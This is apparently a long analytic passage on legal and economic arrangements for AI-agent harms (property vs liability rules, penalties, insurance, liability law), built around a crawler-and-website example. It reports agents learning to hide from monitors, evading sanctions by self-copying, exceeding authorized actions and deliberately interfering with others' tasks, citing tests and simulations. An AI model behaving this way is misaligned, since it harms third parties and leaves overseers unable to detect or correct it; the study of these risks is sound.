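When bargaining cost nothing, the crawler ran at half speed no matter who held the right. Suppose instead that a deal with the ordinary website costs 15 to negotiate, and that a court spends 5 to assess damages or compensation. The table shows each side's result before these costs. Under rule one, the two sides split the gain from the deal evenly.

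| Rule | Speed | Agent | Website | Cost | Joint total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One: ask permission | Half | 30 | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Two: act and pay damages | Half | 60 | 0 | 5 | 55 |
| Three: act unless paid to stop | Full | 100 | −50 | 0 | 50 |
| Four: stop when compensated | Half | 100 | −40 | 5 | 55 |

Under rule three, a deal would add only 10 to the joint total and cost 15, so the two sides don't make one and the crawler stays at full speed. Under rule one, the crawler can't visit at all without a deal, so a deal is worth 60 and the two sides make one. Rule one leads to a better speed than rule three but a lower total, because the deal costs more than the slowdown is worth.

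In general, if a deal costs *t* and an accurate assessment costs *a*, the totals for this website are:

- rule one: 60 − *t*, as long as *t* is below 60
- rule three: 60 − *t* if *t* is below 10, and otherwise 50
- rules two and four: 60 − *a*

If AI agents reduced the cost of a deal from 15 to 2, both property rules would give 58 and do better than damages. But the server logs that help two programs agree on terms could also help a court assess the harm, so *a* might fall too.

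Assessments can also be wrong. Under rule two, as with a Pigouvian charge, the agent stays at half speed even if the website's losses are greatly overestimated, but it returns to full speed if they are underestimated by more than a quarter. The total is then 45, which is 50 minus the 5 spent on the assessment. If this happens in a fraction *q* of cases, the average total is 55 − 10*q*, so rule two does better than rule three only if *q* is less than one half.

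Under rule four, the court estimates what the agent loses by slowing down or stopping. The website pays for a half-speed crawl as long as the estimate is between one-seventh and four-thirds of the actual loss. The main danger is therefore an overestimate, whereas under rule two it is an underestimate.

Courts usually measure harm by market value, which leaves out an owner's personal attachment. Krier and Schwab expect courts to underestimate harm more often than they overestimate it, because people who value their property at less than the market price tend to sell it. A volunteer's attachment to a website would be hard to prove, whereas a firm's lost revenue from slower crawling might appear in its accounts. This is an argument for rule four, although that rule would make the volunteer pay the firm.

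The best rule also depends on the website. The sturdy site loses nothing when the crawler visits, so requiring permission wastes 15 on a deal. The crawler should stay away from the fragile site, so giving the agent the right wastes 15 on a deal to keep it out. For one site of each kind, the total is 130 under rule one and 135 under rule three. Under rule two with accurate damages, it is 155 if only sites that suffer harm go to court. This fits Calabresi and Melamed's advice to use liability rules when it is unclear who can avoid the harm more cheaply. If a court knew that every site was fragile, it could let them all refuse and save the cost of assessing damages.

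### The dispute over the standard advice

Calabresi and Melamed justify liability rules mainly by the cost of bargaining. In one example, 100,000 townspeople would each pay $100 for a park on land that belongs to 1,000 owners, who each value their parcel at $8,000. The park is therefore worth $10 million and the land $8 million. If it costs $1.5 million to exclude people who don't pay for the park and to persuade the owners not to hold out, building the park is still worthwhile. But if officials could value the land and the benefits for less than $1.5 million, going through the market would waste money.

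Later writers simplified this argument into a rule that favors property rules where bargaining is cheap and liability rules where it is expensive. Krier and Schwab object that this ignores the cost and inaccuracy of assessing damages. In their example, a polluter could prevent $120,000 of harm for $100,000, but the judge estimates the harm at only $90,000. The polluter therefore pays the damages and keeps polluting, although preventing the harm would cost less overall.

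Krier and Schwab also argue that the costs of bargaining and of assessing damages tend to be high in the same cases. A website that can hide its losses from a crawler can also hide them from a judge, and a harm that affects thousands of people is hard to negotiate over and to assess. People may also have less reason to learn how to bargain if courts readily award damages whenever bargaining fails. Krier and Schwab conclude that high bargaining costs alone don't justify a preference for liability rules.

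Kaplow and Shavell (1996), in *Property Rules Versus Liability Rules*, find that liability rules and pollution taxes do better than property rules for some important kinds of harm, even if courts have only limited information. When nobody can bargain, damages equal to the average harm are enough to get this result.

The three websites illustrate why. Their average loss is about 67 at full speed and 33 at half speed. If the agent owed these amounts at every site, it would keep 33 per site at full speed and 37 at half speed, so it would crawl all three at half speed. The joint total would be 110, before the cost of finding the average. Without bargaining, the total would be 100 if the agent could crawl freely and 0 if every site refused. Average damages produce a higher total because they lead the agent to choose the best speed for the average site, whereas the property rules result in either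 full speed or no crawling.

Krier and Schwab ask how a judge would find the average harm, since this requires knowing the possible levels of harm and how likely each is. Kaplow and Shavell have suggested that experts could draw up tables of standard losses for courts to use. Such tables might suit crawlers, because their traffic is easy to count and they visit many similar sites.

Kaplow and Shavell are less certain about cases where people bargain imperfectly. In *Do liability rules facilitate bargaining?* (1995), they expect liability rules to remain better in these cases, but call this a guess. In their example, total welfare without bargaining is $90 under a liability rule and $70 under a property rule, and perfect bargaining would raise both to $100. If the parties make only half of the worthwhile deals, the totals are $95 and $85. Bargaining adds more under the property rule, but not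 enough to close the initial gap.

That article replied to Ayres and Talley's *Solomonic Bargaining* (1995), which had argued that liability rules can also make bargaining more honest. Suppose the law lets a crawler visit any site at full speed for fixed damages of 50. A site that would lose 80 has a reason to pay the crawler to stay away. A site that would lose 20 would gain from receiving 50, and it might offer access for 30 if the crawler thought a visit was worth less than 50. The kind of deal a site proposes therefore reveals whether its loss is above or below 50. Under a property rule, the site can refuse crawlers, so it is always a seller and always has a reason to exaggerate its loss.

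This effect depends on damages being the same for every site, which Ayres and Talley call untailored damages. If a court matched the award to each site's actual loss, the site would know better than the crawler what the crawler would owe, which could make bargaining harder.

Ayres and Talley reply in *Distinguishing between consensual and nonconsensual advantages of liability rules*. They concede that their original example didn't separate better bargaining from the advantage a liability rule has before any bargaining, and claim only that liability rules might improve bargaining in some cases. Even this claim counts against the view, which they attribute to the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, that property rules are always more efficient when bargaining costs are low.

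*Exchange Efficiency* (2024) shows that, under relatively mild assumptions, trade can be efficient even if people can take a good by paying much less than it is worth to its owner. *Optional Law in Property* records an objection from several property scholars, who point out that the examples in this debate aren't really about property law and argue that property rules should remain the default in that field.

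The case for average damages is strongest when bargaining is impossible, such as when an agent harms many people it can't identify. A crawler and a single website can often communicate, so the choice between rules depends more on whether they can agree on a price at a lower cost than a court could set one.

### When a price is too weak

Calabresi and Melamed explain why the law punishes theft with more than the value of the goods, even if liability rules are often efficient. If thieves only had to pay an official price, they could turn a property rule into a liability rule whenever they liked. That price only approximates what the goods are worth to their owner, so a thief's willingness to pay it doesn't show that the thief values them more. The thief also knew whose goods they were and could have offered to buy them, whereas a driver can't negotiate in advance with everyone who might be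 hurt in an accident.

A crawler is usually more like the thief, because it has a site's address before it sends the first request and could ask for permission. An agent that overloads a server it didn't know it was using is more like the driver.

Suppose the ordinary website has a right to refuse and uses it, but the crawler visits anyway. If the only consequence is damages of 50 for a full-speed crawl, the agent's principal still gains 50. The refusal is effective only if the penalty exceeds the agent's whole gain, which is 100 at full speed and 70 at half speed. The penalty has to be higher still if the website can't always trace the crawler.

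### How compensation changes the victim's precautions

The two sides of the debate over bargaining set aside the question of what victims do to protect themselves. The cache from the earlier example, which costs 15 and raises the joint total to 85, shows why this matters. Rules three and four leave the loss with the website, so it would buy the cache instead of losing 50 or paying 30 for a slower crawl. Under rule two with full compensation, as under a Pigouvian charge, it wouldn't buy the cache, and the total would be only 60. (These totals leave out the cost of assessing damages.)

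A court could give the website a reason to protect itself by awarding only part of its loss:

| Share of loss awarded | Agent's speed | Website buys the cache? | Joint total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | Full | Yes | 85 |
| 70% to 75% | Full | No | 50 |
| Above 75% | Half | No | 60 |

At an award of 60%, for example, the website would bear 20 of the 50 it loses when the agent crawls at full speed, so it would spend 15 on the cache. If no cache were available, the same award would lead to full-speed crawling with no protection, and the total would be 50 instead of 60. Partial compensation therefore works well only if the victim can prevent the harm more cheaply than the agent can.

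Another solution is to base the award on what a well-protected site would have spent or lost, whatever this site did. Suppose the court awards 15 for a full-speed crawl and 10 for a half-speed one. The agent keeps 85 at full speed and 60 at half speed, so it chooses full speed. The website receives 15 with or without the cache, but it loses 50 without the cache, so it buys one. The total is again 85. The court has to know that the cache exists and what it costs, which may be easier to establish than the loss at a particular site.

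Choosing a location is also a precaution. If Spur had owed full compensation to everyone who moved in near its feedlots, Del Webb would have had little reason to build elsewhere. Making the developer pay gives later developers a reason to consider what is next door before they build.

Excessive compensation can make harm profitable for the victim. If a court awards 12 for a half-speed crawl that costs the website 10, the website gains 2 from each crawl and has a reason to attract crawlers.

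### Rights that nobody can sell

Property and liability rules both allow an entitlement to change hands at some price. Calabresi and Melamed give several reasons for forbidding a transfer. One is that a sale can harm third parties, as when a landowner sells to a polluter and the neighbours are too numerous to organize a counteroffer. The state could tax the sale by the amount of the harm, but if the tax would be so high that no polluter would ever pay it, a ban saves the expense of assessing the harm.

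Other harms have no acceptable price. Many people would be distressed to see someone sold into slavery, but no court could put an objective value on their distress. The law may also stop people from making choices they would regret, or let them bind themselves in advance, as Ulysses did by having himself tied to the mast. Calabresi and Melamed mention future generations too, who may inherit a damaged environment they can't restore.

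If the rule were applied to AI agents, a clinic could reasonably sell a crawler faster access to its public web pages, since the clinic pays for the server. It shouldn't be able to sell access to its patients' records on the same terms, because the patients would suffer the harm without having any part in the deal. Similarly, a firm could forbid its own agent to disclose passwords, however much the agent is offered, in case another agent talks it into a bad bargain.

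A ban on sales doesn't rule out compensation. People can't sell a kidney, but someone who loses one in a car accident can still receive damages. The patients could likewise claim damages if an agent obtained their records despite the ban.

Bans on selling a right can also redistribute wealth, sometimes while being justified on other grounds. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a town whose residents have a right, which they cannot sell, to water free of a chemical factory's waste. The ban might be justified by saying that clean beaches are good for the residents, when its real effect is to preserve a resort for the wealthy and put local people out of work. A rule that no website may sell access to crawlers would raise the same suspicion if it mainly protected firms that had already collected the data they needed.

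### Where an impact penalty fits

Calabresi and Melamed treat a fee on discharged waste as another way to administer rule two, because a public body sets the price the polluter must pay to proceed. A Pigouvian charge on the crawler also fits rule two, although the money may go to the authority instead of the website.

A fixed impact penalty resembles a liability rule because the agent can proceed whenever its gain exceeds a set penalty. But the penalty depends on how much the agent changes, not on how much the website loses, and nobody is paid. The website also gains no right to refuse the crawler or claim damages. If no other law applies, the agent operates under rule three. Its principal is free to let it crawl, and its designer has chosen to restrain it.

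At the ordinary website, a suitable penalty weight does better than any of the four rules because it achieves the total of 60 without the cost of a deal or an assessment. For one site of each kind, the best weight gives a total of 110, the same as average damages, because both apply one scale of prices to sites with very different losses. The websites do worse under the penalty, though, because it pays them nothing. Average damages pay each site about 33, leaving the sturdy site 33 better off and the fragile one 57 worse off. Under the penalty, the sturdy site gains nothing and the fragile one loses 90.

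Some impact limits work more like inalienability rules. Nayebi's agent puts low impact strictly above its task, so a website owner who wanted to sell the agent faster access to the site could offer nothing that would change its choice.

Designers also have to consider how a penalty combines with the law. Suppose a designer has set the weight at 65 and a court then makes the principal liable for damages. Either measure alone leads the agent to crawl the ordinary website at half speed. If the agent counts both, its score at half speed is 70 − 65 − 10 = −5, so it does not crawl the site and the joint total falls from 60 to 0. The designer would have to lower the weight to get the agent to crawl the site again.

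## Who pays when an agent causes harm

Damages of 50 slow a crawler only if someone who can change its behaviour bears the loss. A penalty can change an agent's behaviour in two ways. In training, it lowers the agent's score, and the training procedure adjusts the agent so that it tends to choose differently. After deployment, a charge or court award takes money from the principal, who can give the agent new instructions, switch to another agent or stop using agents.

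### An agent that learns to hide

Training can penalize only the harm that the trainer detects. Suppose the crawler can disguise its traffic as human visitors, and monitoring catches a fraction *d* of disguised crawls. With penalties of 50 and 10, a disguised crawl scores on average 100 − 50*d* at full speed and 70 − 10*d* at half speed. Full speed scores higher whenever *d* is below 75%, so the agent learns to hide instead of slowing down. If monitoring catches half of the disguised crawls, the trainer could double the penalties to make up for the crawls it misses. Half speed would then score best, but it would still score higher in disguise (60) than in the open (50).

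An agent may also learn a narrower lesson than its trainer intended. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) compares such an agent to a puppy that learns not to urinate in the living room but still does so in the bedroom.

A fine doesn't retrain an agent that is already in use. Its language model may read about the fine, but usually nothing changes the model's underlying tendencies. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) studied sanctions in a simulated town where every resident was an agent built on a Grok model. The agents could steal, punch one another and set fire to buildings. In the study that let victims report crimes from anywhere, one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one game hour, and offenders took revenge on agents that had reported them.

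A signed record of every action proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% for witnesses alone. Four of five matched pairs of runs had less crime with the record, but the main offender kept committing crimes. There were no crimes when software refused criminal actions before they took effect, though the researchers had helped design that software. They used only one model, and the main offender's prompt had pushed it towards crime, so other agents may respond better to sanctions.

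### A principal that can't see or correct its agent

Kolt (2025) explains in *Governing AI Agents* why the second route is also unreliable. An agent may act too fast for a person to follow, or do work that its principal isn't skilled enough to judge. Close supervision also takes up the time that delegation is meant to save. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they can fail in the same ways. Gabison and Xian add that language models may flatter or deceive the people who supervise them.

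Even when the principal has little control over how the agent behaves, a bill can still affect whether it uses the agent at all. Suppose the principal can't slow its crawler down and must choose between full speed and no crawl. If it owes full damages, it will keep the crawler away from the fragile site, where the bill of 150 exceeds the gain of 100. It will still send the crawler to the ordinary site, where the joint total is 50 instead of the 60 that a slower crawl would give.

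This works only if the principal owes damages even when it couldn't control the agent. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that if liability depends on control, operators can escape it by not controlling their programs.

Principals also have a reason to make their agents hard to trace. Arbel and colleagues imagine a user who lets an assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' agents. Three months later, the FBI discovers that the home network has been using nearby networks, including a defence contractor's. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one made the decision or on whose behalf.

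### When the principal can't pay

Even a principal that a court can identify may have too little money to cover the harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzed how people and firms behave when they can't pay all the damages they owe. Suppose the crawler's principal passes its gains on to its owners, so that a court can reach only 20. At full speed, the crawler costs the ordinary website 50, but the principal pays only 20, and it and its owners keep 80. At half speed, the principal pays the full 10, and they keep 60. The agent therefore crawls at full speed, and the website bears the remaining 30. Half speed is better for the principal and its owners only if the court can reach more than 40.

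The same cap discourages precautions against accidents. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of causing harm of 50, and a test costing 3 would remove the risk. The expected harm is 5, so the test is worthwhile. But a principal with assets of 20 expects to pay only 2 without the test, so it skips it. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows that parties whose assets are less than the harm they might cause take too little care and engage in the harmful activity too often.

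Software makes this problem worse because a small firm can act on a large scale. A firm with assets of 20 that causes a thousand ordinary websites to lose 50 each could pay each only 0.02. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes a similar danger with start-ups that offer AI legal services to thousands of users, because one systematic error could cause far more damage than the start-up could pay for. For large firms, limited assets matter mainly in catastrophes, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). That paper also cites strong evidence from environmental law that firms unable to pay behave as Shavell predicts.

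### Agents that copy themselves to escape

An agent might also escape a sanction aimed at it by cloning itself and obtaining new credentials. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with people, who can't easily change their bodies or social ties to escape punishment, and compares it with "phoenix companies", which owners set up to carry on a business without its old liabilities.

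A deposit can make a new identity expensive. Suppose a registry requires each crawler to deposit 31 and keeps the money if the crawler exceeds half speed. Full speed gains the principal an extra 30, so breaking the limit would lose the principal money, and a replacement crawler would need another deposit. One deposit for a whole fleet would not be enough, because a hundred copies crawling different sites could gain an extra 3,000 and forfeit only 31. But separate deposits for the hundred copies would tie up 3,100 of an honest operator's money.

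Leibo and colleagues also suggest recording which agent created which and putting new agents from a penalized operator on probation. Companies that provide the underlying models could refuse to serve agents without a valid registration. The registration requirement would be harder to enforce against an operator that runs a downloaded model on its own computers.

### Funds, bonds and insurance

Leibo and colleagues propose a "digital peculium" to make sure money is available for victims. In Roman law, a *peculium* was a fund that an owner let a slave use to do business, and it capped the owner's liability for that business. The modern version would require an agent to have registered capital or insurance. A capped fund has to be large enough to affect the agent's incentives, and a fund of 20 would leave the crawler's unchanged.

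*Delegation Rights* suggests insurance, bonds and escrow for agents that work inside a user's account on a platform. High-risk providers might have to buy insurance or post a bond before an agent could be certified. A bond puts the provider's own money at risk, while insurance spreads the cost of accidents over many premiums. The table compares these incentives for the principal that could prevent an expected loss of 5 by paying 3 for a test. It assumes an insurance premium equal to the expected harm.

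| Arrangement | Expected cost without test | Expected cost with test | Does the principal test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets or fund of 20, no insurance | 2 | 3 | No |
| Fund or bond of 50 | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| Full insurance, insurer can see the test | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| Full insurance, insurer can't see the test | 5 | 8 | No |

In the last case, the insurer charges 5 either way because it can't tell who has tested. The principal then has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance. It would refuse a cheaper test costing 1, which it would have bought when an accident could cost it 20. Shavell likewise finds that, in general, compulsory insurance improves care if insurers can observe it and weakens care if they can't. For agents, the value of insurance therefore depends on logs and tests that an insurer can check.

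The law has to make this insurance compulsory, because a principal with assets of 20 has little reason to pay a premium of 5 to avoid an expected bill of 2. Such requirements can also exclude useful activity. A volunteer with 20 in savings couldn't post a bond of 50, even if their crawler was worth much more than the harm it was likely to do.

### Developer, deployer and user

The company that developed the agent, the company that deployed it and the person who gave it the task could all be liable for the same crawl. Kolt would divide liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to compensate for it. These may be different parties. A start-up that sets its crawler's speed can prevent the damage most easily, but the developer of the underlying model may be the only one able to pay.

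US law already offers several ways to hold a principal liable for harm caused by a human agent. Kolt draws on the *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of the case law. Under it, a principal is liable for harm caused by carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent. Gabison and Xian apply these ideas to chains of AI agents. Someone who picks an unsuitable agent could be liable for negligent selection. If that agent then recruits others, its principal is more likely to face a claim for negligent supervision.

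An employer can also be liable for an employee's wrongdoing even if the employer wasn't careless. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that this applies only if the employee has committed a tort, a wrong the victim can sue over. An AI agent can't commit a tort if it has no legal duties to breach, so the Institute considers giving agents duties of their own. Product liability avoids this problem because the victim sues over a defect in the product. That works for a crawler that ignores its speed limit, but not for one that works as designed and follows a user's harmful instructions.

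*Delegation Rights* makes each party responsible for the risks it is best placed to control. The provider would be responsible for an agent that exceeded its authority or ignored a rate limit, and the account holder for knowingly giving the agent unlawful instructions. A platform would be responsible for carelessness in basic security, and an independent certifier for a grossly negligent review.

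This allocation requires someone to work out what went wrong. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues that human and machine contributions can be impossible to separate. It proposes replacing the search for a cause with liability for the enterprise as a whole, or with sector-specific schemes that compensate victims without proof of fault. Such schemes save the cost of an investigation, but a careful firm benefits less from its care if it pays the same as a careless one.

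### Whether agents should own assets

Arbel and colleagues want the law to act on agents directly, because even a careful principal can't foresee or watch everything an agent does. They propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run, which could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. An action would count as the company's only if it carried a secure digital certificate, so a website could check whether an agent's promise to crawl it slowly was binding.

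The proposal assumes that agents will try to avoid losing the company's money because almost any goal requires computing power, which costs money. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect agents that run an A-corp to supervise their subordinates, and they expect badly run A-corps to go out of business.

Kolt doubts that financial incentives will work well on agents. By default, an agent doesn't value money or freedom for its own sake, and many of its failures come from incompetence, which a fine can't fix. Making agents value their own money would create a conflict of interest with their principals, and making them value freedom could lead them to resist being shut down. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that the law would have to decide which copy of a model was the legal person and whose debts survived when two systems merged. It also notes that the law may not need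 more legal persons, since the AI companies already are legal persons.

An A-corp would still need enough assets to pay for the harm it causes. One with assets of 20 would recreate the problem it was meant to solve, unless its owners were liable for damages above that amount. Arbel and colleagues would let courts hold the owners responsible for harm the owners could reasonably have prevented.

The case for agent-owned assets is stronger when no principal exists. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. They compare it to a ship, which a court can seize and sell to pay a claim if the owner doesn't appear. Seizing the agent's money would compensate a victim even if the agent didn't care about losing it.

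### Current and proposed law

Some recent laws narrow the excuses companies can use. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff still has to prove that the defendant is liable. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business and rejected the defence that users could check them.

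The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for injuries and for certain damage to property and data. If a crawler slowed down a website and the owner lost only money, the owner would have no claim under the directive. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

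In the United States, the White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, but experts say existing law may not cover rogue agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). *Agents of Chaos* (2026) likewise finds no established doctrine for failures by autonomous agents. One developer has warned investors that it may face claims "even where the customer configured, deployed, or supervised the agent" (quoted in *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026).

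Proposals in Congress differ on who should pay. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). Developers could be liable for defective designs, and deployers for misuse or unauthorized changes. A deployer could ask the court to drop it from a case if the developer was available and solvent (Barnes & Thornburg, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, 2025). That condition helps keep victims from losing the only defendant able to pay.

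Under the same bill, a foreign developer would have to name a representative to receive legal papers before it could offer its system in the United States. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the Attorney General would keep a public register of these representatives. The register would help a website's owner find a crawler's developer, but not the user who sent the crawler.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that a bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. Criminal penalties could deter people who have too little money to fear damages.

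The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, has drafted a model bill that would make developers of the most advanced AI models liable for all catastrophic harm their models cause. Victims wouldn't have to prove a defect, and deployers and users would be exempt. The institute's alternative proposal would let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, with each party's share based on its contribution to the harm. It would also void business contracts that shift a leading developer's liability to others. Such contracts could leave victims with a claim against a start-up that couldn't pay.

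The law on agents' contracts is more settled. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, lets electronic agents form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. Under the federal E-SIGN Act, using an electronic agent doesn't by itself invalidate a contract if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. A crawler's agreement to slow down can therefore bind its principal without making the crawler a legal person. Courts may still have to decide whether the principal is bound when the agent agrees to something it had no authority to accept.

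## Which arrangement fits which deployment

A website can sell permission to a crawler only if someone asks before the visit. Several recent tests of language-model agents recorded what the agents damaged as well as whether they finished their tasks, which gives some idea of how often the agents could have asked first.

### Side effects in recent tests

SABench, the benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, has 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the changes the user authorized. Eleven models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. In about half of the runs with unauthorized changes, someone outside the workspace could see at least one such change, such as an email to a customer.

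Ambiguous requests caused the most trouble. If a user asks the agent to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" and two emails fit, the agent should ask which one. Agents were instructed to ask in such cases, but acted without asking in 38.8% of runs. On the other tasks, the rate of unauthorized changes was 8.4%. The overall rate therefore depends on the share of ambiguous tasks in the benchmark, which has 45 among its 201 tasks.

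Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on 150 programming tasks in *VeriHarm-Bench*. In one task, a user wants a script that merges one file into another and can run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. An agent met this requirement by emptying the second file, which nobody had asked it to change. On average, the agents completed 95% of the tasks, but they caused the damage being tested for in 58.2% of runs and finished without it in only 37.0%. Chen and colleagues adjusted the tasks' wording until another model did damage, so the 58.2% doesn't estimate how often ordinary requests go wrong.

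In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) ran 16 models on tasks in simulated apps. They then repeated the tasks with up to four complications, such as a message from someone trying to change the user's instructions, or text suggesting a change in an app that the task didn't involve. Irreversible effects outside the task rose from 1.5% of runs to 20.0%, and attempts to change an app outside the task rose from 0.5% to 17.9%. A designer who tested agents only without these complications would see few side effects and might set the penalty weight too low.

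None of these benchmarks measured whether the agent could have asked the victim. The answers below are inferences from how the tasks work.

| Harm | Who bears it | Could the agent have asked first? |
|---|---|---|
| Message or invitation sent in error | The recipient, or a person it mentions | Usually, because the agent has their contact details |
| Deleted or overwritten file | The file's owner | Often, if the system records the owner |
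| Another task stopped to free a resource | Whoever started that task | Sometimes, because the agent may see the task but not its owner |
| Loosened permissions or exposed passwords | Anyone whose data an intruder later reaches | Rarely, because nobody knows who that will be |

Even when agents notice a conflict, they often don't ask the user what to do. In ClashBench, where a new task needs a resource that an existing task is using, Xie and colleagues found that agents explicitly recognized the conflict in 64.7% of runs and deliberately interfered with the existing task in 68.5% of those runs. When agents reported the conflict, they stopped and left the decision to the user only 19.4% of the time.

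### Six conditions

The number of affected parties matters most for bargaining. In experiments, two agents usually reached a deal, but in one test three agents rarely divided goods fairly. The risk of free riders and holdouts is a stronger reason to expect bargaining to fail in large groups. Penalties and charges avoid this problem because they don't need everyone's agreement.

Asking permission also requires knowing in advance who will be affected. If nobody knows, a penalty can still restrain the agent beforehand, and a court can award damages later if the harm can be traced. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a harmful purchase with several causes: a seller's page, the software that retrieved it, the model that followed it, the permission to place orders, and a review process that let the order repeat. A court can divide responsibility only if someone has kept records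 that connect these steps.

The third condition is whether anyone can measure the harm. A charge or an award of damages needs a figure that an outsider can establish, such as lost sales. Bargaining suits losses that only the victim can judge, though the victim may exaggerate them. If nobody can measure the harm, a penalty can use a rough proxy such as traffic or the number of files changed.

If an agent can easily undo its mistakes, it makes sense to let it act and correct them afterwards. Otherwise, the safeguard has to come before the action. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a legal standard of care under which an agent must describe any action that is irreversible or affects third parties, and get confirmation before taking it. But the person who confirms may not be the one harmed. In Shi and DiFranzo's *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), for example, a booking agent cancels another passenger's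 travel.

Shi and DiFranzo also examined 63 public papers and documents about agent systems. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of what the agent did, but only two clearly showed a way to recover from mistakes, and only one showed a way for people to challenge an action. The sample isn't representative, and companies may have controls they don't describe. Still, a designer shouldn't assume that an agent's actions are reversible just because the system logs them.

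Two agents cannot bargain in time when the harm comes faster than they can exchange offers, or when it continues while a person approves the terms. A penalty or price fixed in advance still works in those cases.

The last condition is whether the payer has enough money. Damages are a weak deterrent for a principal that can't pay them, and there is strong evidence of this from environmental law. *The Agent Economy* (2026) recommends starting with liability for the agent's human sponsor and gradually moving towards insurance and collateral posted by agents. Requiring payment before the act avoids the problem, and an impact penalty requires no money.

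A charge might also influence an agent directly if the agent knows about it. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) gave nine models a choice between a sure amount and a gamble. Attaching an external consequence changed the choices of eight models, nearly always towards the sure amount. The gambles were over tokens, so the result is only weak evidence of whether an agent would slow down to spare a website. A more cautious agent might also avoid harmless work.

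| Condition | Situation | Arrangement favoured | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected parties | One or two | Bargaining | Experiments, mostly with invented money |
| | Many | Penalty or charge | Mainly theory |
| Known in advance | Yes | Permission or bargaining | Theory |
| | No | Penalty before, damages after | Theory |
| Harm measurable | By an outsider | Charge or damages | Theory and simulations |
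| | Only by the victim | Bargaining | Theory |
| | By nobody | Penalty based on a stand-in | Gridworld and game experiments |
| Can be undone | Yes | Act first, then repair or pay | Theory |
| | No | Permission, or a ban if the harm is grave | Theory, plus tests of asking first |
| Time to negotiate | Enough | Bargaining | Experiments |
| | Too little | Penalty or preset price | Theory |
| Payer's solvency | Can pay | Charge or damages | Theory |
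| | Can't pay | Penalty, deposit or compulsory insurance | Evidence on firms, theory for agents |

The conditions can conflict. Suppose an agent is about to delete the only copy of a stranger's family photographs. The principal is rich and a court could award damages, but money wouldn't bring the photographs back. Whether the harm can be reversed should therefore be considered first, and here the agent should ask the owner before deleting anything. If money can repair the harm, the parties should negotiate when they can reach a deal for less than it would gain them. Otherwise, damages or a charge can work if someone can measure the harm and collect the money. A penalty covers the remaining cases and can also back up the other arrangements. This order is a judgement from theory, since no experiment has compared all the arrangements on the same harms.

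### A crawler and one website

Bargaining suits the crawler's case because only one party is affected, its address is known, and the crawler can wait for an answer before it starts. A slowdown usually ends when the traffic does, and server logs record part of the harm.

Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl system lets a site's owner allow a crawler, block it or charge a flat price per request. A flat price can work even though the second unit of traffic does more damage than the first. The first unit is worth 70 to the crawler and the second 30, so at any price between 30 and 70 per unit, the crawler buys one unit and crawls at half speed. At a price of 40, the crawler gains 30, and the site gains 30 after subtracting the damage. The owner has a reason to choose a price in this range, because selling both units at 30 would bring in 60 but cause 50 in damage, leaving a gain of only 10.

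The payments are technically feasible. *I Made My Website Charge AI Agents A Penny Per Page* (Mohanadasan, September 2026) describes a test in which a Claude agent paid the site's price. But WotWP's *Can you charge AI bots for reading your site?* (2026) reports that pay per crawl was still in closed beta in December, that it works only on crawlers that agree to pay, and that nobody publishes what they pay. According to Godberry Studios, the company Stack found that some bots stopped sending requests when faced with a price. That protects the server, but it forgoes a gain if the crawl was worth more than the harm it caused.

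Finding the other party is also still a problem. In Cloudflare's *The next step for content creators in working with AI bots*, website owners complain that crawler operators don't know how to reach them. Default settings matter more when deals are difficult. Constantin (2026), in *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up*, reported that from 15 September Cloudflare would by default block AI training bots from pages with advertising. The crawler's operator would then have to start the negotiation for access to those pages.

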